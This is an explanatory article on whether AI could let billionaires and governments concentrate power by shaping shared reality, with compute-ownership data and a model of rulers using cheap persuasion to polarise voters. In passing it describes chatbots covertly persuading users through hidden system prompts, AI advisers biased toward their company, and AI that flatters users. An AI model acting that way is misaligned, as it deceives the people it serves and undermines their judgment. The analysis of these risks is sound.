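# Could AI let billionaires and governments fake shared reality and escape the voters?

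## The argument and the ideas behind it

Some economists, political scientists and AI researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could free a small elite from the control of voters. This elite would consist of people with far more wealth or state authority than other citizens, such as the owners of large AI companies or the heads of a government. They might use AI to shape what citizens believe, and might also use it to replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation they need today. Writers on the subject call the outcome power concentration, meaning that a few people who face little check come to make the decisions that affect everyone. Elections could continue, but they would no longer hold anyone to account.

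### How elections hold officials to account

Electoral accountability is the power of voters to remove officeholders for what they did in office. It requires citizens to learn what an official did, judge it against a shared set of facts, and vote, and it requires the vote to have consequences. Shared reality, which some writers call shared epistemics, is the set of facts and trusted sources that citizens have in common. It lets citizens who disagree judge the same events. For example, two voters can disagree about whether a tax is fair as long as both know that it passed and who voted for it.

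Suppose a governor gives a $40 million road contract to her brother's company and hides the paperwork. Voters can hold her accountable if a reporter finds the paperwork, residents believe the report, and enough of them vote against her to remove her from office. This process can fail at any point. She may have let a purchasing program pick the winner, so that nobody can trace the choice to her. The paperwork may never surface, or half the state may think it is forged. Voters may believe it but find that her only rival on the ballot depends on the same company for campaign money. Or she may lose, while the company keeps winning contracts because the governor's office no longer decides who gets them.

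Economists who model elections separate two functions of the chain. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) calls them effective accountability, in which elections give politicians a reason to make an effort, and electoral selection, in which voters keep the politicians whose qualities they value. The two can conflict, because stronger incentives may make it harder for voters to learn what sort of politician they have. Both depend on information. A governor who expects her contract to stay hidden has less reason to behave well, and voters who never hear of it cannot tell her from an honest rival.

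The chain is weak in practice even without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy’s Information Problem*, Ross (2025) points out that American officials win re-election at historically high rates while failing to respond to what most Americans want. Ross attributes this partly to citizens' limited capacity to find and process information about policy.

Giving voters better information has had uneven results. *Information and electoral accountability* (IGC 2019), from the International Growth Centre, a research body that works on developing economies, reviews several studies. In Indian slums, researchers distributed newspapers with report cards on politicians just before an election, and the better performers gained votes. In Mexico, independent audits that found corruption cost the incumbent party votes, but turnout also shifted and challengers did not benefit. In Uganda, areas that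 received scorecards on their members of parliament did not re-elect better ones. The review gives some reasons: voters may not believe the information, they may care more about other things, and politicians adapt. Informing voters privately had a consistently weak effect, while official findings that reach people through the media may have a larger one.

These results could weaken the argument about AI, since a public that is barely swayed by true information may also be hard to sway with false information. But they could also strengthen it, since accountability that is already weak may be easier to break.

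### The argument in steps

The case runs roughly as follows.

1. A few companies and governments control the most capable AI.
2. That control gives them influence over what people see and believe.
3. Voters who hold false beliefs about what officials did, or who cannot tell what to believe, cannot punish them for it.
4. As AI takes over work, rulers and owners come to need citizens less.
5. So the people in power become hard to remove, or elections remove people who no longer decide much.

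Control of AI is already concentrated in a few companies. Training and running AI models takes compute, meaning specialised computing capacity. Much of it belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large networks of data centres (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. There are also few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Open-weight models spread control more widely, because their developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter the models.

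Some of AI's influence over belief exists now, and some is forecast. A chatbot's operator already writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that users usually do not see. The operator could use that prompt for stealth persuasion, which means arguing for a view in ordinary conversations without telling the user. Measuring how far this would move opinions requires experiments.

It is close to a truism that voters cannot punish officials for something they have never heard of, such as a secret contract. It is uncertain how many voters AI would mislead or confuse, and whether there would be enough of them to change an election result. Confusion may come from synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI produces. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Once people know that deepfakes exist, a guilty official can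 dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

The boldest part of the argument is the forecast that rulers will need citizens less. It rests on a comparison with rentier states, which live more on income from a resource such as oil than on taxes on their citizens' work. It also assumes much more capable AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, though she would still worry about moderate concentration.

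The conclusion therefore rests on two arguments, and one could fail while the other held. Deception and confusion break the middle of the chain, where citizens learn and judge, while loss of leverage would break the end even if voters knew everything. Hadshar describes a future United States that combines the two. Citizens still have the vote, but parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters go along because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy and investment.

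*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated influence alone does not establish that people would be permanently disempowered. Anyone making that case must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

### Who makes the argument

Hadshar wrote one of the few general introductions to the subject, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. She describes three dynamics. Power grabs are deliberate seizures of existing institutions with the help of AI, such as military coups, and can lead to unaccountable rule regardless of what voters believe. Economic forces could make some actors so rich that they can sway or bypass governments. Epistemic interference, which bears most directly on shared reality, is the erosion, deliberate or not, of most people's ability to understand events and act together in their own interest. Hadshar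 thinks the three reinforce one another, because wealth buys influence over information and a confused public is slower to resist further concentration of power. She calls epistemic interference the "least well-studied" of the three. In a post announcing the profile, *New 80k problem profile*, she added that she had found "surprisingly little analysis" of how it would happen concretely or how much it would matter.

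Jackson and Woolley (2025), two scholars of disinformation, make a more conventional version of the argument in *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*. They predict three long-term harms: AI will replace communication between politicians and the public, it will concentrate wealth and power until only a façade of democracy remains, and it will starve the remaining sources of reliable news. The Spanish edition, *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026), includes an example of the first harm that predates today's chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules and received 22 million. About a third came from automated accounts created by telecommunications companies and another third from a single computer science student, so officials could have learned very little from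 the comments about what the public thought.

Jackson and Woolley assume far less than Hadshar does. They treat AI as a normal technology whose effects depend on human choices, set aside runaway AI, and place the dangers years or decades away. Hadshar's worst cases depend on AI that can do most human work, and some also depend on a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better ones.

Critics of oligarchy start with wealth and bring in AI only later. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz (2024) argues in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* that since the 1980s one or a few technologically dominant firms have come to monopolise each sector of the American economy, and that permanent market power brings political power. In an interview with Green (2026), *‘Capitalism has to become more humane’*, he says that monopoly profits pay for lobbying, that politicians who rely on the money are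 unlikely to rein in the companies that provide it, and that social media platforms earn more when falsehoods stir up activity. He expects AI to add doctors, lawyers and engineers to the workers displaced by technology. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, likewise thinks existing inequality will magnify AI's harm.

Naudé (2025), in *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs*, tries to support this family of views with data, and finds that democracy scores fell as the number of billionaires rose. This is weak evidence, because many unrelated trends ran over the same years and the country comparison covers only the ten places with the most billionaires. Two of the ten, Germany and Canada, have stayed stable. Naudé suggests that this is because their billionaires' fortunes come more from industry, finance and retail than from digital technology. That is possible, but ten cases are too few to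 test it.

### Private owners and governments

The argument has a private version and a governmental one. In the private version, the owners of AI companies steer chatbots and platforms, and spend on elections, until officials depend on them. In the United States, they can spend through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. In the governmental version, a ruling party or head of state uses AI to watch citizens, filter what they read and run the administration. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes corporate concentration to advantages in data and computing power, and state concentration to surveillance and automated governance. It predicts that both would have similar effects, reducing individual agency and centralizing control.

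People who share the general worry disagree about whom to fear. According to Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, some mostly fear the chief executive of an AI lab and others a head of state. Some think the danger lies in one ruler or a handful, while others would also object to hundreds or thousands of people having unchecked power.

Owners and governments may also join forces. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* finds that hostility to democratic oversight unites them. Hadshar imagines such an alliance in a profile for 80,000 Hours. In 2029 the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. The leading company takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block that company's merger with a rival, the council's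 economic models predict collapse. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger mostly use products of the two companies and are told that it serves the national interest, and the president's proposal fails.

Billionaires and governments could just as plausibly be rivals. Jackson and Woolley suggest that billionaires may want to keep some features of democracy because a powerful autocrat would threaten their independence. Still, Jackson and Woolley think some of AI's richest promoters would rather replace the state than capture it. Governments can also pressure companies. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* cites the Trump administration's "anti woke AI" executive order as one effort to turn chatbots into political and cultural chokepoints. This rivalry complicates remedies because, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it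 harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### Deliberate deception and unplanned drift

Citizens could lose their understanding of events even if no one set out to deceive them. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar lists four sources of epistemic interference, ranging from accidental to deliberate.

The speed of AI progress is the least deliberate factor. If events move faster than people can follow, those with the best AI systems and the most compute may be the only ones who understand what is happening. Lack of transparency is partly deliberate, because companies and governments have reasons to hide what they do, but it may also be hard to share information about AI capabilities without leaking something sensitive. A company might deliberately train its AI adviser to favour the company's interests, or might never notice that training had biased it. Persuasion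 and manipulation campaigns are wholly deliberate. Hadshar imagines AI-run lobbying that tailors an approach to each member of Congress, with offers of money and help with re-election.

She admits that the list may leave out important things and include harmless ones, and she doubts that epistemic interference alone would produce extreme concentration. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, she extended the concern to journalists and judges, who may come to rely on AI to sort the information they work from. Bias in that sorting could weaken a check on power even if voters' opinions stayed the same.

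Deception and drift require different evidence. A leaked instruction or an insider can expose deception, but a search for culprits would miss drift because no one is behind it. Anyone who claims drift is happening has to show a measurable decline in what people understand, not just a general sense that things are confusing.

### The main sceptical replies

- Persuasion is harder than alarmed writers assume, and Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours cited research by Hugo Mercier and colleagues which found that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources.
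- Cheap fakes add little to an internet already full of misleading material, which is how Jackson and Woolley explain why the 2024 elections did not bear out the worst predictions.
- Almost nobody wants extreme concentration, including most of today's powerful people, who would lose out to whoever came first.
- Strong institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from, as Norway's did when it became rich in oil.
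- AI may stay too weak, or spread too widely, for any one group to gain a lasting lead.
- The same technology can help citizens see political reality more sharply and contest power, as *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes.
- Democracies have broken up concentrated private power before, and Kurz himself told Green that he expects them to do it again, perhaps after a severe crisis.

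## Who owns the computing power, the money and the models

The argument starts from the claim that a few companies and governments control the most capable AI. "Control" is ambiguous here, because the company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner of Colossus 1, a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and Anthropic, a competing lab, as its user. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for this site and part of a second one, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). SpaceX could decline to renew the lease, but owning the building gives it no say in how Anthropic's chatbot answers a question about taxes. Anthropic's managers decide that, and the people who can replace those managers have final authority.

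It therefore helps to look separately at who owns the hardware, who uses it and who runs the companies.

### Chip design and manufacture

The supply of AI chips depends on fewer companies than anything built on top of it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory used in these chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch their finest features.

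A new AI chip designer would struggle to get parts, even with a good design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon bought nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. They also took 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Ordinary advanced silicon is easier to get. The four companies used only about 11% of it, because phone and computer makers buy it too.

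### Data centres, and how Epoch AI counts them

At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's holdings at the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of comparison. Almost 4 million of those come from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself.

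Epoch AI gives Meta roughly 10% of the world total, which leaves about 61% for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together. On this count, the claim in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone hold over two-thirds looks too high.

No public register lists who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, using reported revenue, average prices and other company disclosures. Dividing those chips among buyers is harder. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue.

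The researchers check these splits against what each buyer spends. Meta's total spending grew so quickly in 2025 that if its share of Nvidia's sales had stayed the same, Nvidia would have been getting a smaller part of Meta's budget in the middle of an AI boom. That seemed wrong, so the researchers raised Meta's share from about 11% to about 13%. They also correct for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, hyperscalers get 3% to 6% more chips.

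Finally, Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI runs the whole model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and reports the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. For Google's TPUs, those percentiles are 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

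This estimate has several weak points. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work. Some chips counted as sold are still with server assemblers or waiting for a building with enough power. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity belongs to smaller owners, and Epoch AI cannot fully separate their shares. The split for 2025 relies on analyst figures mostly from 2024. In its newsletter, Epoch AI described the same data more loosely, as "about two-thirds", up from about 60%.

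Five companies probably own about 70% of the world's AI compute. Their share seems to have risen since 2024, but this is less certain, and the rise may already have stalled. Nvidia reported that its sales to hyperscalers grew more slowly than its sales to other customers in the quarter ending January 2026, though one quarter doesn't establish a trend.

The shares also go out of date quickly. The computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026, so Google may not own all the new ones.

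### The United States and China

Computing power is concentrated by country as well as by company. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That lower figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice that US rules generally allow.

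China does not look close to catching up in hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

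Still, 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 was about a million H100-equivalents, close to what Anthropic was using at the time. The gap matters a great deal in a race to build the most capable model, but much less to a government that wants to filter what its own citizens read.

### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The totals cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

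| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own |
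| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

OpenAI's figure is the most certain of the large ones because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the two companies divide chips between their labs and other uses.

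The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks perhaps 16 million were running worldwide at the time, so the leading labs used well under half of the total. Some of the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and fields such as biology and robotics.

A good deal of the computing power also goes to recommender systems, the software that picks which posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put their share of Meta's compute at about half. That half may matter as much for shared reality as the half that trains chatbots. OpenAI's users, about one billion people, know they are using an AI product, but someone scrolling through Instagram or reading the AI summary above Google results gets AI-selected information without asking for it. Google and Meta own the hardware, the models and the apps, while OpenAI and Anthropic own little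 hardware and have to rent computing power.

The labs' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI applies those growth rates to OpenAI and Anthropic, starting with a combined 20% of world compute. Their share would grow by a third each year (four divided by three), double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI does not expect the trend to last that long, since spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and could not keep more than doubling unless AI greatly sped up economic growth. But even a few years of it would give the two companies a much larger share.

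### The money

Few organisations can afford to compete at this scale. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, meaning what they spend on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the full year come to between $720 billion and $740 billion:

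- Amazon: about $220 billion, some of it for warehouses and other retail infrastructure
- Google: $195–205 billion
- Microsoft: $170 billion
- Meta: $135–145 billion

None of the four has given a spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extended the trend and projected that hyperscalers would spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

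The companies can no longer pay for this comfortably out of their own earnings. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from the year before. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies are therefore raising money from outside investors, which is making ownership harder to trace. Meta, for instance, will hold only a 20% share in data centres in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. Investors will hold the majority, but Meta will lease the finished buildings and decide what runs in them.

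### Who controls the companies

Many technology companies that sell shares to the public issue more than one class of stock, so that a small group, usually the founders, keeps most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 did this. Zuckerberg keeps a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX.

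Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The public can buy ordinary shares, but together these can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google hold stock with no vote except where the law requires one. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

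The trust may be unable to restrain the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. But the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to be in charge from then on. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their share follows the split among public shareholders.

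When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and dismiss the directors of the for-profit company. Microsoft held just over a quarter of the for-profit company after the restructuring.

These structures protect a lab from investors who care only about profit, which is how Anthropic justifies its own. But the same rules leave hardly anyone outside the lab able to remove the people in charge, so it is hard to protect the lab without entrenching them.

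Besides its voting shareholders, a lab that rents its chips depends on the companies that lease them and lend it money. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Google has no ordinary vote at Anthropic, but it supplies the chips, provides much of the money and sells a rival model. That probably gives it some influence, although nothing in these terms lets Google decide what Anthropic's models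 tell people.

### Does competition spread the power?

Sceptics can accept all of these figures and still deny that anyone dominates. Five well-funded labs with different owners compete at the frontier. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that Epoch AI cannot say with confidence which had more compute. A voter who suspects one chatbot of bias can ask another the same question.

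That protects against one company's bias only if its rivals don't share it. If all five labs wanted lighter regulation, asking a second chatbot would not expose a slant toward it. The rivals also do a lot of business with one another. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Google has a stake in Anthropic.

Open-weight models are a stronger reply, because anyone can download them. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months on its general index of capabilities since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. In cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A newspaper that distrusts the big labs could run such a model under its own instructions, and the developer could not later change those instructions.

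But running a downloaded model takes chips, and serving it to many people takes a great many. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its users. At the end of the year, that share would have been about 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than ten times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Most organisations that want to offer an open-weight model widely will have to rent capacity, often from the same hyperscalers, whose clouds already host these models. Open weights therefore do more to stop a lab from dictating what every chatbot says than to reduce the power of the companies that own the data centres.

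Falling prices also help, but only partly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Small newsrooms and campaign groups can therefore afford abilities that only the best models had a year ago. The most advanced AI is still expensive, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand was outrunning supply. How much falling prices help citizens depends on whether they need AI that is good enough to check a claim or AI as good as what the most powerful people have.

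Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the shrinking cash flows described above show why investors were nervous. Owners can lose fortunes in a few weeks, so they are not invulnerable, but a lower share price does not take away their votes. The Anthropic founders' share will carry 50.1% of the votes whatever the stock is worth. A crash could also leave fewer owners if weaker companies had to sell their data centres to stronger ones.

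### From ownership to political control

The chip industry shows why dominating a market does not necessarily bring political power. ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, a stronger position than any AI lab has, but the United States and its allies restrict where it can sell them. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls effectively closed that market. Nvidia has also needed US government licences to sell some of its chips in China.

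In each case a government overruled a company that the whole industry depends on. To escape that kind of authority, owners of AI would need more than hardware, such as influence over what voters believe or who wins elections, and ownership figures don't measure that influence. But the export controls are not wholly reassuring to someone who fears governments more than billionaires. Five American companies hold about 70% of the world's AI compute, so an administration that wanted to influence what AI systems tell people would need to pressure very few firms.

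## Why cheap persuasion gives rulers a reason to divide the public

An administration that could influence what AI systems tell people might gain more from dividing the public than from winning everyone's agreement. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a ruler who needs majority support, and who may want different policies later, can benefit more from an evenly divided public, because persuading a few people is then enough to change which side has a majority.

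The work is theoretical and uses no data on real rulers. A year after it appeared, it seems to have no revised version or published reply.

### The set-up

Suppose a government decides each year whether to put a tariff on foreign steel. Let *p* be the share of citizens who support it. The tariff passes if *p* is above one half and fails if *p* is below. At exactly one half, the ruler chooses.

Whether the ruler wants the tariff depends on the state of the world, *s*. She wants it when *s* = 1 (say, foreign producers are flooding the market) but not when *s* = 0. Each year *s* equals 1 with probability π, whatever happened the year before. The ruler observes *s* and can then pay to move opinion before the majority decides. She gains *H* if she gets the policy she wants and nothing otherwise.

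Moving support by a distance *x* in either direction costs *c*(*x*). The cost is convex, meaning that each further percentage point costs more than the last, because, Kunievsky argues, winning over a small group is much easier than winning over a whole society.

A well-meaning leader who sees the need for a tariff before the public does would have the same incentive as a selfish one.

### The last year in office

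In the final year, the ruler has no future to plan for. If the majority already agrees with her, she does nothing. If it doesn't, she raises support to exactly one half, since going further would cost more and gain her nothing. She does this only if it costs less than *H*, so the largest gap she will close, Δ, is the one for which *c*(Δ) = *H*.

For example, let *H* = 1 and *c*(*x*) = *kx*², where a higher *k* makes persuasion more expensive. Then Δ = 1/√*k*, so at *k* = 25 she will close a gap of at most 0.2. If she wants the tariff and 35% of citizens support it, raising support to 50% costs 25 × 0.15² = 0.56, less than the tariff is worth to her, so she pays. If only 25% support it, the cost is 1.56, so she gives up.

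Suppose AI cuts *k* to 4. The limit rises to 0.5, so no public is too hostile to be worth persuading. Raising support from 25% to 50% costs only 0.25.

### The year before

With another year to come, the ruler may spend money on persuasion even when she already has her way. Suppose that this year she does not want the tariff, and only 35% of citizens do. There is an even chance that she will want it next year, and she would then have to raise support by 15 points. Raising support partway now would make that cheaper, because the cost of persuasion is convex, so two small increases cost less than one large one.

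She picks a new level of support, *q*, that minimises *k*(*q* − *p*)² + βπ*k*(½ − *q*)². The first term is her cost now, and the second is her expected cost next year, with β as the weight she gives to next year's costs. She does best by closing a fraction βπ/(1 + βπ) of the gap between *p* and ½. With β = 0.9 and π = ½ that is 31%, so she raises support for the tariff from 35% to about 40%, which shrinks the majority behind her own current policy from 65% to about 60%. This costs her 0.05 now and lowers her total expected cost from 0.25 to 0.17.

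Kunievsky proves that the pull toward an even split remains when the game has no final year. The ruler either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to one half, and once it gets there she keeps it there. Greater patience and higher stakes strengthen the pull. Better forecasting can weaken it, because a ruler who is nearly sure she will want the same policy next year has little need to guard against changing her mind. AI might improve both forecasting and persuasion, and these effects could work against each other.

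Kunievsky also concludes that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift toward an even split, but this is only partly right. The proof changes the cost of persuasion today but holds the value of next year's position fixed. If AI makes persuasion cheaper in both years, *k* cancels out of the sum above, and the ruler closes 31% of the gap whenever she acts, whatever the value of *k*. Cheaper persuasion does make her act from more starting points. At *k* = 25 she leaves support of 25% alone, while at *k* = 4 she raises it to about 33%.

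Preparing also helps her less as persuasion gets cheaper. Starting from 35%, it saves her 0.08 at *k* = 25 but only 0.01 at *k* = 4. If persuasion were nearly free, she could wait until she needed a different majority. The public would still end up evenly split the first time she changed the majority, because she would stop pushing at 50%.

### A rival who governs next

The incentives change if a rival will be in power next year. Kunievsky assumes two elites that take turns governing and always want opposite policies. An evenly split public is then dangerous for whoever governs now, because the rival can also win a majority with little effort.

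Suppose the ruler wants the tariff this year and 60% of citizens support it. If she leaves support within Δ of one half, her rival will get his way next year whatever the state of the world. If she moves it at least Δ from one half, overturning the majority will cost him at least as much as he would gain, so he will leave it alone. Kunievsky calls these areas of firmer agreement "semi-lock" regions. The lock is only partial because it fixes the policy, which the ruler herself may no longer want by next year.

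With *H*, β and π as before, the price of persuasion determines what happens:

| Price of persuasion (*k*) | Support at which the rival gives up | What the ruler does at 60% | What the rival does next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55% | Nothing, because the majority is already safe | Nothing |
| 25 | 70% | Raises support to 70% | Nothing |
| 4 | 100% | Nothing, because safety costs too much | Cuts support to 50% if he opposes the tariff |

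At *k* = 25, moving support to 70% costs the ruler 0.25 and gives her an even chance next year of a policy she wants, which is worth 0.45 today. At *k* = 4, she would need unanimous support for the same chance, and that costs 0.64, more than it is worth. So a fall in *k* from 400 to 25 makes the public more united, while a further fall to 4 leaves it open to division. Below 4, no semi-lock region exists.

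Kunievsky's simulations of a longer contest between elites produce a similar result. Their competition tends to preserve broad public agreement while persuasion is fairly expensive, but when persuasion is cheap, neither side can protect a majority and opinion drifts to an even split.

### What the ruler wants, and what division means

The model shows that a ruler could have an incentive to divide the public, but whether real rulers have it depends first on whether they value a large majority. In the model, a ruler with no rival gains nothing from support above 50%, because she cares only about passing her policy and cannot lose office. When a rival governs next, a larger majority helps her only if it stops him from overturning her policy. It does not help her stay in power, because the two elites take turns on a fixed schedule regardless of public opinion. A real president who hopes for re-election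 wants more than a bare majority. She also relies on polls with errors of a few points, so aiming for exactly 50% would often mean losing. Both reasons would lead her to aim further above 50% than the single-ruler version predicts.

The incentive also depends on a majority still deciding policy, because a ruler who could ignore the public would gain nothing from dividing it. This argument is therefore in some tension with the forecast that AI will free rulers from needing citizens. Rulers who need citizens less have less reason to manage their opinions.

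Another simplification is to consider only one yes-or-no issue. Citizens who split evenly over steel may agree that the ruler is corrupt and vote her out for that. They can also be evenly split without being hostile to each other. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that AI can deepen disagreement while making political discussion more civil.

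An even split also doesn't mean that people hold moderate views. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) told chatbots to move Americans toward the midpoint of a seven-point scale. This reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points on aid to Ukraine and about 10 on immigration. Chatbots can evidently be used to reduce polarization, the opposite of what Kunievsky's ruler wants. In the immigration experiment, though, human persuaders and a written list of arguments did about as well as the chatbot.

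If AI divided a country, that would not prove that anyone had planned it. *AI and Social Media* describes how platforms that recommend content to keep users engaged can polarise voters, and the parties then follow. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI adviser that tilts its answers toward what each user would like to believe. Users who don't know about the tilt mistake flattery for information, and their beliefs drift apart.

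Kunievsky's model makes one prediction that these explanations do not, which is that a ruler with a comfortable majority for her policy will sometimes pay to weaken that majority. Leaked instructions or budgets showing a government doing this would be strong evidence for the theory, but Kunievsky gives no such case.

### Citizens and opponents who push back

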